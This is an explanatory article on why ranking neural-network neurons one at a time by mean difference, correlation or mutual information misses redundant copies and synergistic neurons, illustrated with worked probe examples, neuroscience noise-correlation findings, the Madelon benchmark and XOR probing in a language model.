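# How one-at-a-time neuron rankings miss redundancy and synergy

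## How neurons are ranked one at a time

A neural network is a computer program made of many small units, called neurons, whose connections change during training until the network does its task well. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such networks. Researchers often want to know where a network represents a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "is French". A common method is univariate ranking, in which the researcher scores each neuron separately against a label (French or not French), sorts the scores and keeps the top few neurons. Statisticians used this method well before anyone applied it to language models, for instance to pick out genes that differ between healthy and sick patients.

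A univariate ranking scores each neuron using only that neuron and the label, so it contains no information about how the neurons relate to one another. Whether this matters depends on the neurons and on what the ranking is used for.

### Activations, probes and the F1 score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "neuron" for units in a model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. It does so because the non-linear function acts on each of these units individually, which makes a single unit more likely to mean something on its own.

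To look for a feature, a researcher needs a probing dataset, which contains activations from many inputs and a label for each input. For "is French" and eight other languages, Gurnee and colleagues used 28,084 passages of parliamentary proceedings and averaged each neuron's activation over each passage. The choice of negative examples matters a lot. If a dataset for "is a politician" contrasts politicians' names with random tokens, a neuron that responds to people in general will score about as well as one that responds to politicians.

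A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the label from activations. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most k neurons:

predict "French" if b + w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ > 0

The a's are the activations of the chosen neurons, and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to the labelled examples. When k = 1, the probe applies a threshold to one neuron's activation.

The usual grade for a probe is the F1 score, which researchers compute on inputs they kept out of the fitting. Write TP for true positives (French texts the probe labels French), FP for false positives and FN for false negatives. Then

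precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy would be misleading here because only about 11% of the examples in the language data are positive. A probe that always predicts "no" would be right about 89% of the time without identifying any French text.

### Three scores on a small table

Take eight texts, four of them French, and two invented neurons.

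| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Neuron A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simplest score is the **mean difference**, which is the neuron's average activation when the feature is present minus its average when the feature is absent. For A this is 3 − 1 = 2, and for B it is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Researchers usually rank by the absolute value, because a neuron that is less active on French text is also informative. For labels with more than two values, such as grammatical gender in some languages, Antverg and Belinkov sum the absolute mean differences over all pairs of values in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021).

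A ranks first only because its activations are on a larger scale. B is the better detector, since it is right on seven of the eight texts (F1 of 0.89), while A is right on six (F1 of 0.75). *Beyond SAEs* (2026) avoids this problem by first dividing each unit's activations by their average non-zero size. The mean differences then become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so B ranks first.

**Correlation** has the correction for scale built in. With the label written as 1 or 0,

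r = cov(X, Y) / √(var(X) × var(Y))

where cov(X, Y), the covariance, measures how far the activation X and the label Y rise and fall together, and var is the variance. A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.77. The weakness of correlation is that it registers only straight-line relations, as Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, point out. Imagine a neuron with middling activations on French text and either very high or very low ones on everything else. Its correlation with the label could be zero, and so could its mean difference, even though its activation gives the label away.

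**Mutual information** covers such cases. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Half of the eight texts are French, so H(Y) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known, and mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Three of the four texts on which A is active are French, as is one of the four on which A is silent. Either way, 0.811 bits of uncertainty remain, so I(A;Y) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. B is silent on three texts, none of them French, which leaves no uncertainty. B is active on five texts, four of them French, which leaves 0.722 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 5/8 × 0.722 = 0.451 bits, so I(B;Y) = 1 − 0.451 = 0.549 bits.

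Real activations are continuous, so Gurnee and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities. Their nearest-neighbour method took about 32 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the mean difference.

One more quantity is necessary for everything that involves several neurons. Conditional mutual information is the number of bits X adds about Y for someone who already knows Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

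Knowing B leaves 0.451 bits of uncertainty about the label. Learning A as well lowers that to 0.406, so I(A;Y|B) is 0.046 bits, about a quarter of the information A provides alone. A adds little because both neurons fire on text 8, the one text where B is wrong.

If B's false alarm fell on text 5 instead, every univariate score would stay the same for both neurons, including the mean difference, the correlation and the mutual information. But I(A;Y|B) would rise to 0.201 bits, slightly more than A provides alone.

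Univariate scores remain standard practice. *Beyond SAEs* ranks units by mean difference and keeps the top one or five, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects 1, 20 or 100 units by mutual information with the label. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes a method that fits a single probe to all the neurons at once, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. This ranking is not univariate, because each weight depends on which other neurons are in the probe.

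### Why researchers rank instead of searching

Testing whole sets of neurons and keeping the best one, instead of ranking neurons one at a time, quickly becomes impractical as the sets get larger. A layer of d neurons contains "d choose k" different sets of size k. In Pythia 410M, one of the smaller models in the open Pythia family that Gurnee and colleagues studied, each layer has 4,096 neurons, which form 8.4 million pairs, 11 billion triples and about 9.6 quadrillion sets of five. At a million sets per second, a computer would need about 300 years to test every set of five for one feature in one layer. The search would take even longer in Pythia 6.9B, whose layers are four times as wide.

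Finding the best subset is NP-hard, as Antverg and Belinkov note, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Cost-Sensitive Best Subset Selection for Logistic Regression* (2023) makes the same point about logistic regression, the usual kind of probe. In *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, Peña and Nilsson prove that some probability distribution produces any given order of the subsets from best to worst, as long as adding variables never makes a set worse. A search that skips even one set of size k can therefore miss the best one and do arbitrarily badly.

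These are worst-case results, and the problem may be easier on real activations. Gurnee and colleagues ran an exact method that can prove a small set optimal, but they first used a univariate ranking to narrow the candidates to the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences. They also set a one-minute time limit, which the method frequently reached.

Ranking, by contrast, only requires computing d scores and sorting them. It also resists overfitting. With quadrillions of candidate sets and a few thousand labelled texts, some worthless sets will match the labels by luck, and a thorough search is likely to find them. Guyon and Elisseeff say that ranking accepts some bias in return for what may be considerably less variance. In their checklist for practitioners, they recommend ranking as a baseline even to people who don't need to assess variables individually.

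### When the top k neurons are the best k

Fisher's criterion scores a neuron by the variance between the classes divided by the variance within them. Guyon and Elisseeff state that ranking neurons one at a time by this criterion is optimal for Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, if the covariance matrix is diagonal, meaning that no two neurons' activations are correlated within a class.

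The reason is that the neurons' contributions then simply add up. Let mⱼ be the difference between the class means for neuron j, and sⱼ² its variance within a class. The squared distance between the two classes, measured relative to the noise, is

D² = Σ mⱼ² / sⱼ²

with the sum running over the chosen neurons. Each neuron brings the same amount whatever company it is in, so the k largest terms give the largest total.

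Cover (1974) showed in *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* that independence within each class is not enough for every kind of measurement. Cover constructed two yes/no measurements where the one that is better when used once is worse when repeated.

In one such example, half the texts are French. A "two-sided" neuron gives the right answer on 80% of French texts and 80% of other texts. A "one-sided" neuron fires on 55% of French texts and never on other texts. Used alone, the two-sided neuron misclassifies 20% of texts and the one-sided neuron 22.5%, so the two-sided neuron ranks higher. But two independent two-sided neurons together still misclassify 20%, because when they disagree, the text is equally likely to be French or not. One neuron of each type misclassifies 14.5%, and two one-sided neurons misclassify about 10%.

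Outside the additive case, a univariate ranking can miss redundancy and fill the top places with neurons that carry copies of one signal. It can also miss synergy by passing over neurons that are informative only together, as when the label depends on whether exactly one of two neurons fires (the XOR function).

### Three aims for a ranking

Researchers rank neurons for at least three different purposes, and how much missing redundancy or synergy matters depends on the purpose.

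**Predicting the label from few neurons.** Here the goal is a small set that works, and a neuron that repeats another wastes a place.

A list of every neuron that carries the feature should include redundant neurons. Kursa and Rudnicki (2011), in *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest*, use genes to explain how finding everything relevant differs from finding a minimal set. A minimal set of genes is useful for designing a diagnostic test, but it doesn't give a thorough understanding of the disease. Understanding how a cancer develops requires knowing all the genes involved, including those that are redundant for diagnosis.

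The full list is also harder to find than the smallest set that predicts as well as all the variables together. Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007) compare the two problems in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*. If the data are noisy enough that every combination of values can occur, and there are plenty of examples, the smallest set is easy to find by starting with all the variables and discarding whatever can be removed without raising the error. Finding the full list is intractable even then, because a variable can look irrelevant until it is considered together with the right other variables. Peña and Nilsson show that, under similar assumptions, finding the best set of a size k fixed in advance also takes an exhaustive search.

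A neuron can predict a feature well without representing it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) probed for 1,500 two-word phrases. The selected neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But in the text that activated each selected neuron most strongly, the neuron was firing on the target phrase in close to 0% of cases. For units from a separately trained dictionary, the figure was about 76%.

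**Finding the neurons the model uses.** A probe can predict a feature from a model's neurons even if the model doesn't use that feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives two reasons. Later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may detect a correlate, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Antverg and Belinkov therefore ask for an intervention, in which the researcher changes the selected neurons and checks whether the model's output changes with respect to that feature and no other.

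Probe accuracy and causal effect can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects changes the answer, although probes recover little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but replacing them no longer affects the answer.

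Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap for a probe that detects truth in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They broke the model's activations into the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations through a small number of active units. They then ranked the units twice, by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only 11 to 14% of the top units were the same in both rankings. Removing these shared units flipped up to 27% of the answers, against about 6% for units that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. When they ranked the units on half of the statements and tested on the other half, removing shared units still flipped more answers, but the difference was much smaller, at 12% against 8.5%.

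## Ten noisy copies of one signal

Suppose that half of a set of texts are French, and that ten neurons all have an activation of 1 on French text and 0 on everything else. The label, whether a text is French, has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing any one neuron's activation removes all of it, so each neuron's mutual information with the label is 1 bit, and the ten scores sum to 10 bits. But the mutual information between the label and all ten neurons together is still only 1 bit.

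The correct way to add up information is the chain rule:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁)

The second term, the conditional mutual information, is zero for an exact copy. Adding univariate scores replaces this term with I(X₂;Y) and counts the same bit twice. Selection rules such as minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance (mRMR) subtract a penalty for this overlap, and partial information decomposition measures it separately.

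Copies of an imperfect detector cause the same problem. Neuron B in the eight-text table scored 0.549 bits. The individual scores of ten copies, all with the same false alarm on text 8, would add up to about 5.5 bits on a question with a one-bit answer.

Researchers who rank neurons often treat the top ten as the best set of ten, which is only safe when the neurons' contributions are additive. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes this problem for two redundant neurons. Mutual information gives both high importance, although either could replace the other after an adjustment to the outgoing weights.

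Exact copies are easy to find because their activations match on every input. But neurons that respond to the same feature usually differ a little, so the value of adding a second neuron depends on how its errors relate to the first neuron's errors.

### Three pairs with the same scores

Guyon and Elisseeff constructed pairs of variables to show this. If we treat the variables as neurons, each neuron's activation averages 1 on French text and −1 on other text. On a plot of one neuron against the other, the two classes are centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each class, each activation is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 1.

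This variation is the "noise", though it doesn't have to be random. French texts differ in topic, length and vocabulary, and these differences change a neuron's activation while the label stays the same. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, similarly call a response in the brain noisy if it varies between repetitions of the same stimulus, even if the cause is a deterministic process unrelated to the stimulus.

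The separation D, meaning the distance between the classes relative to the noise, is 2/1 = 2 for one of these neurons. If the classes are equally common and the threshold lies midway between the averages, then

accuracy = Φ(D/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. A single neuron is therefore right on Φ(1) = 84.1% of texts.

The sum of the two activations has class averages of 2 and −2, which are 4 apart whatever the noise is like. Its standard deviation depends on how the noise in the two neurons is correlated.

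If the noise is independent, the variances add, and the standard deviation of the sum is √2. The separation rises to 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and the accuracy to 92.1%. Guyon and Elisseeff conclude that such variables are not truly redundant, even though each looks like a repeat of the other.

If the noise is perfectly correlated, both neurons are too high on the same texts by the same amount. The standard deviation of the sum is 2, so the separation is still 2 and the second neuron adds nothing.

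Anti-correlated noise helps most. When one neuron's activity is too high, the other's is too low, so adding them cancels the errors and keeps the signal. If the noise remaining along the line between the class centres has a standard deviation of 0.1, the separation is about 28, and the classes almost never overlap.

Every univariate score is the same in all three cases. Each neuron has a mean difference of 2, a correlation of 0.71 with the label and mutual information of about 0.49 bits. A researcher who looked only at these scores could not tell a useless second neuron from one that makes the classification almost perfect.

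### What ten copies are worth

The same reasoning works for any number of neurons. Let n neurons each have a mean difference of δ and a variance of 1 within each class, and let the noise in every pair of neurons have correlation ρ. The mean difference of their sum is nδ. The variance of the sum contains n variances, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ:

variance of the sum = n + n(n − 1)ρ = n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

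Dividing the squared mean difference, n²δ², by this variance gives

D² = nδ² / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Since the neurons are interchangeable, no other linear weighting does better than the plain sum. With ρ = 0, the formula becomes D² = nδ², the additive case in which a univariate ranking is optimal. With ρ = 1, it becomes D² = δ², the same as for one neuron. Only small groups can be strongly anti-correlated, because ρ can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for ten neurons.

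Suppose, for example, that ten copies have δ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, and that an eleventh neuron has a mean difference of only 1 but noise independent of theirs. Squared separations add for independent groups of neurons, so one copy and the eleventh neuron together have D² = 4 + 1 = 5.

| Neurons in the probe | D² | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 4.00 | 2.00 | 84.1% |
| Two copies | 4.21 | 2.05 | 84.8% |
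| Ten copies | 4.40 | 2.10 | 85.3% |
| Unlimited copies | 4.44 | 2.11 | 85.4% |
| One copy and the weak neuron | 5.00 | 2.24 | 86.8% |
| Ten copies and the weak neuron | 5.40 | 2.32 | 87.7% |

One copy and the weak neuron together do better than ten copies, and better than any number of copies could. But the weak neuron ranks eleventh, so a researcher who keeps the top ten leaves it out. The tenth copy raises D² by about 0.005, while the weak neuron would raise it by 1.

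Adding unlimited copies raises the D² of the first one by only 0.44. An independent neuron adds more than that if its mean difference is above 0.67, a third of a copy's, so the weak neuron could be even weaker and still add more than the copies.

Accuracy rises from 84.1% with a probe on the top neuron to 85.3% with a probe on the top ten, and has nearly stopped rising by then. In this example it levels off because of the order in which the neurons entered the probe, so the plateau is not evidence that the rest of the layer contains little more about French.

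Something similar may happen with real neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google, to recognise AI-written text, and compared a one-at-a-time ranking with a penalised probe. For four of the text generators tested, the ranking kept 238 to 784 neurons, while the probe did at least as well with 58 to 74. Copies would explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't prove that the extra neurons were copies.

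### Shared signal and shared noise

Two neurons can be correlated over all the texts for two different reasons, so treating highly correlated neurons as copies and deleting one of each pair can be a serious mistake.

Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006), in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, distinguish signal correlation from noise correlation in biological neurons. Signal correlation is correlation between the neurons' average responses as the stimulus changes. Noise correlation is correlation between their fluctuations around those averages while the stimulus stays the same. In a language model, signal correlation comes from both neurons responding to French, and noise correlation comes from both responding to something else that varies among texts with the same label.

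Suppose two neurons respond to French and also to accented letters. A Portuguese text full of accents activates both, so both wrongly indicate French. A third neuron that responds to common French words should not make this error, because it shares the signal with the first two but not this source of noise.

With equally common classes, the overall correlation between two of the neurons in the formula is

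(δ²/4 + ρ) / (δ²/4 + 1)

Two strong detectors with δ = 6 and completely independent noise have an overall correlation of 0.9, so they look like near-duplicates even though combining them raises the separation from 6 to 8.5. Overall correlation can also hide a very strong relation between neurons. In the anti-correlated pair with δ = 2, the signal raises the correlation and the noise lowers it, leaving it at about zero. To measure noise correlation, a researcher has to compute the correlation separately among the French texts and among the other texts.

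The sign of the noise correlation also matters. Averbeck and colleagues explain that noise correlation between two neurons reduces the information they carry when it has the same sign as the signal correlation, and increases that information when the signs differ. Suppose that one neuron's activation rises by 2 on French text, another's falls by 2, and their noise has a correlation of 0.9. Subtracting the second from the first removes most of the noise and doubles the signal, for a separation of 8.9. Yet a ranking by absolute mean difference gives the second neuron the same score as another copy of the first.

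### Noise correlations in the brain

Neuroscientists encountered this problem before interpretability researchers did. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) asked why a trained observer isn't far better than a single neuron at detecting subtle changes in what the observer senses. A single neuron can often detect these changes about as well as the observer can, even though the observer has many such neurons and averaging their responses should remove much of the noise.

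Zohary and colleagues recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously while repeating the same stimuli, and found an average noise correlation of only 0.12. They showed theoretically that even this weak correlation can substantially limit what a pool of neurons can signal. In the separation formula, D² approaches δ²/ρ as n grows, so with ρ = 0.12 a pool of any size gives no more separation than about eight (1/0.12) independent neurons.

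Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke derive the same formula for neurons that either fire or stay silent. In their example with a correlation of 0.1, the squared separation is 9 for 100 neurons and only 10 for 1,000 neurons. If the noise were independent, these values would be 100 and 1,000.

To measure the effect in recordings, neuroscientists take all the trials with one stimulus and shuffle each neuron's responses among them, separately for each neuron. This removes the noise correlations but leaves each neuron's own statistics unchanged. The equivalent for a language model would be to shuffle each neuron's activations separately among the French texts, and then among the other texts. No univariate score would change, even if the accuracy of a probe on the whole set of neurons changed a lot.

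Checking neurons in pairs may not reveal the problem. Averbeck and colleagues describe a model population in which the noise correlations are at most 0.1. These correlations change the information carried by two neurons by less than 1%, but they reduce the information carried by a few thousand neurons by a factor of almost 25.

Neuroscientists still disagree about whether noise correlations set a ceiling on information in real brains. The formula has a ceiling because it assumes that all the neurons are alike, so the shared noise looks just like a change in the signal. *Information-limiting correlations* (2014) argues that only noise correlations of this kind limit information, and that removing other correlations won't necessarily add any. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (2021) later reported signs of such a limit in the visual cortex of mice.

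Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, using recordings of about 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in each of five mice. They find that shared noise makes the neurons redundant but doesn't line up with the signal closely enough to cap the information they carry. In one mouse, they infer that information grows roughly with the square root of the number of neurons. This extrapolates beyond the neurons they recorded, but it is a reason to treat ten interchangeable copies as close to a worst case. In a more varied population, a good probe can find weightings that cancel part of the shared noise.

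### When the copies are worth keeping

The extra copies are mostly wasted places only when ρ is high. With independent noise, the same ten neurons would reach a separation of 6.3 and an accuracy of 99.9%. With ρ = 0.12, the average that Zohary and colleagues measured, they would reach 4.4 and 98.6%. If a probe can use only two neurons and ρ is below 0.6, the univariate ranking gives the better pair, because two copies are better than one copy and the weak neuron.

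Trained networks can contain copies that are worth averaging. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They kept a random subset of the layer's neurons, switched off the rest and measured the error without retraining. In a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, about 100 random neurons out of the layer's 512 were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly.

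Beyond roughly that size, the gap between the test error and its limit shrank in proportion to 1/√n as neurons were added, the same rate at which averaging independent measurements reduces their error. Doimo and colleagues also found that they could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly from such a subset, and that the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. These results show that a layer can hold many copies of the same information with mostly independent noise, and that this improves the network's predictions. Each copy is a group of 50 to 200 neurons, depending on the task, so the results don't show that single neurons duplicate one another.

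The copies appeared only if training penalised large weights and continued until the network made no errors on its training images. Doimo and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why very wide networks generalise well. Once the network has learned what the task requires, additional neurons repeat it and average out the noise, when they might otherwise have fitted irrelevant details of the training data.

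A researcher looking for every neuron that carries the feature will want the copies too, however correlated their noise is. Deleting one of ten copies will probably do very little to stop a model from using the information that a text is French. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons in a language model where removing any single one barely changes the predictions. A selection method that kept one of the six and rejected the rest as redundant would mislead the researcher about where the behaviour comes from.

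For this purpose, it helps that a univariate ranking puts copies next to each other at the top. But a list of ten would leave out an eleventh copy, so it makes more sense to keep every neuron above a chosen score than to keep a fixed number. The researcher also has to measure the noise correlations to tell whether the listed neurons are near-copies or independent detectors, because their individual scores are identical in both cases. Ten near-copies together reach an accuracy of 85.3%, while ten independent detectors reach 99.9%.

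## Neurons that are informative only together

A neuron that scores zero in a univariate ranking can still improve a probe in two ways. It can be a suppressor, which carries no information about the label by itself but cancels noise in another neuron, and a linear probe can use it. Or it can be part of an XOR code, where the label depends on how two activations combine and no linear probe on those two neurons can recover it. Both are cases of synergy, and they are easy to confuse because a univariate ranking misses both. But they require different methods to find and lead to different conclusions about what the model represents.

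### Suppressor neurons

Let the label Y be 1 for French texts and −1 for other texts, with both equally common. Neuron 1's activation is Y + Z, where Z is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. Neuron 2's activation is Z.

Neuron 1 has a separation of 2/2 = 1, so it is right on Φ(0.5) = 69.1% of texts and carries about 0.16 bits. Neuron 2 behaves identically on French and other texts, so its mean difference, correlation and mutual information with the label are all zero. Yet neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is exactly Y, and a linear probe with weights of 1 and −1 is right on every text. By the chain rule,

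I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁) = 0.16 + 0.84 = 1 bit

The neuron with a score of zero adds about five times as much information as the other neuron provides alone.

For example, neuron 1 might respond to French and to formal writing, while neuron 2 responds only to formal writing. If French texts are no more formal than other texts, neuron 2 alone can't help a probe detect French. But the probe can use neuron 2 to subtract the part of neuron 1's activation that comes from formality.

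Two real neurons are unlikely to share all of their noise. If their noise has correlation ρ, the best linear probe removes the part of neuron 1's noise that neuron 2 predicts. A fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance remains, so

D² = δ² / (1 − ρ²)

where δ is the separation of neuron 1 alone, here 1.

| Noise correlation | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 71.8% |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 87.4% |
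| 0.99 | 7.09 | 99.98% |

A suppressor hardly helps when its noise is only moderately correlated with the detector's, but at a correlation of 0.9 it raises accuracy by 18 percentage points. That same correlation made ten copies of a detector only slightly better than one.

Guyon and Elisseeff constructed a similar pair to warn against the common shortcut of discarding the lowest-ranked variables before applying a method that considers variables jointly. The exact search by Gurnee and colleagues began with this shortcut, so it would have missed any suppressor with a mean difference near zero.

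Without such a filter, suppressors aren't especially hard to find. A linear probe fitted to all the neurons gives them substantial weights, and greedy forward selection would add neuron 2 immediately after neuron 1. But a large weight doesn't mean that a neuron responds to French, and neuron 2 doesn't belong on a list of neurons that carry the feature. It might still belong on a list of neurons the model uses, because if a later neuron subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, removing neuron 2 will make the model worse at recognising French.

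### XOR and parity

Now suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two neurons is active, and that all four combinations are equally common.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

The label is "yes" half the time whether neuron 1 is active or silent, so neuron 1 alone carries 0 bits about the label. The same is true of neuron 2. Together they determine the label, so the pair carries 1 bit.

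A linear probe answers "yes" if b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ > 0. Getting both "yes" rows right requires b + w₂ > 0 and b + w₁ > 0, which add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0. Getting both "no" rows right requires b ≤ 0 and b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0, which add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both conditions. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four rows right, for instance by answering "yes" whenever at least one neuron is active (the OR function), so its accuracy can't exceed 75%.

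The probe can solve the problem if it also receives the product of the two activations, because the label (with "yes" as 1) equals a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂. In their checklist, Guyon and Elisseeff advise adding products of variables suspected of interacting, as far as computing resources allow, but a single layer can have millions of pairs of neurons.

The two neurons are also uncorrelated with each other, so a table of correlations between neurons wouldn't reveal the pair, but correlations measured within each class would. The correlation is −1 in the "yes" rows, where one neuron is active exactly when the other is inactive, and 1 in the "no" rows. A linear probe can't use this difference because it only compares averages of weighted sums.

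XOR is the two-neuron case of parity, where the label is "yes" if an odd number of n neurons are active. Any subset that leaves out even one neuron carries 0 bits about the label, because the missing neuron is equally likely to be active or silent and reverses the answer if it is active. With three or more neurons, even the pairwise correlations within each class are zero. In greedy forward selection, none of these neurons improves the score when added first, and a search for five-neuron parity that has found four of the five scores no better than one that has found none.

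A univariate ranking misses both neurons in an XOR code completely only if each is active half of the time. Suppose two neurons are each active on 10% of texts, independently of each other. Both are active on only 1% of texts, so XOR is almost the same as OR, and a linear probe reaches 99% accuracy. The label has 0.68 bits of uncertainty, and each neuron alone provides 0.21 bits of information about it, so a univariate ranking would probably find both neurons. Exact XOR codes are therefore a special case, though a researcher can create one by balancing a dataset so that each neuron is active on half of the examples.

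### The Madelon benchmark

The organisers of a 2003 variable-selection contest at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, wanted a dataset in which no variable was informative alone. *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark* (Guyon, 2003) describes the program they used to generate it. The program places a cluster of 250 points around each of the 32 corners of a five-dimensional hypercube and gives 16 clusters one label and 16 the other. The five coordinates are the useful variables. The program then adds five random linear combinations of them, ten repeats of variables it has already made and 480 variables of noise, and flips 1% of the labels. Contestants received 2,000 labelled examples with the variables in random order.

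According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Madelon* (2008), clusters are labeled at random, so Madelon is not an exact parity problem. A threshold on one coordinate divides the corners into two groups of 16. Parity would put eight corners of each class in each group, but random labels usually leave a small imbalance, so the threshold would classify about 57% of the corners correctly on average.

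When Guyon tried the program on a small XOR-like problem, one of the linear combinations separated the classes fairly well on its own. In the XOR table, the sum of the two activations is 1 in the "yes" rows and 0 or 2 in the "no" rows. A neuron that computed this sum would carry the whole bit, although its mean difference would be zero. Whether information is synergistic therefore depends on which units a researcher scores. Re-expressing a layer's activations in other units, as a sparse autoencoder does, can turn a synergy into a signal in one unit, or the reverse.

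Before the contest, Guyon tested a simple method that ranks variables one at a time and feeds the best into a linear classifier. Its error rate was 41%, compared with 10% for a nearest-neighbour classifier given only the five useful variables. The gap reflects the choice of classifier as well as the ranking, since a linear classifier would do badly on this problem even with the right variables.

The contest attracted 78 research groups. *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, reports that all the groups that did best on Madelon used a Gaussian kernel. A classifier of this kind judges a new example mainly by the labelled examples closest to it, so it can separate clusters that no straight boundary can. The organisers' slides, *Results of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge* by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, give the scores. The top-ranked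 entry used 8 of the 500 variables and had an error rate of 7.17%. Another reached 6.61% with 24 variables, made up of all 20 informative ones and four that were noise. An entry that used all 500 variables had the lowest error, 6.22%, but it came a week later, when contestants could also train on the validation labels. Joint methods could find the informative variables, but a good nonlinear classifier could do well without selecting them first.

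Simple univariate methods did well on the other four datasets, which came from real problems such as recognising handwritten digits and detecting cancer from blood samples. Guyon and colleagues conclude that ranking by correlation was very effective, even though it kept more variables than necessary because it didn't remove redundancy. The overall winners used univariate significance tests on some of the datasets to cut the number of variables to a few hundred.

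This suggests that synergy without any univariate signal is uncommon in practice, but for at least one dataset the evidence is circular. To prepare the drug-discovery data, Guyon ranked 139,351 variables with a univariate score, kept the top 100,000 and scrambled the lower-ranked half to serve as noise. Any low-scoring variable that was useful only in combination was therefore discarded or scrambled before the contest began. Guyon acknowledges that this design favours the score used for the ranking.

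### XOR directions in a language model

Samuel Marks's *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) reports surprising experimental evidence about XOR in language models. Rohin Shah had suggested that when linear probes can read two features from a model, they can often read the XOR of those features too, even if the model has no obvious use for it. Marks found this implausible and set out to disprove it.

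Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest, as in "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy." Marks then tested whether linear probes could read features from the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, at the final full stop. The activations came from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

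One of the labels was true when a statement either began with "Alice" or contained the word "not", but not both. It's hard to see why a model would need this, but a linear probe could read it with near-perfect accuracy. Marks got similar results with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

Marks found this strange for two reasons. First, N features have about 2ᴺ possible XORs, far more than a model could learn to represent one by one. Second, linear probes should then fail on new kinds of data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature A on texts where feature B is always absent. On these texts, A and "A XOR B" have the same label, so the probe should learn a mixture of both directions. When B is present, the two directions give opposite answers, and if they are equally strong, accuracy should fall to 50%. In practice, probes often generalise. A probe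 for truth that Marks trained on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements, though one trained on statements without "not" did less well on negated ones.

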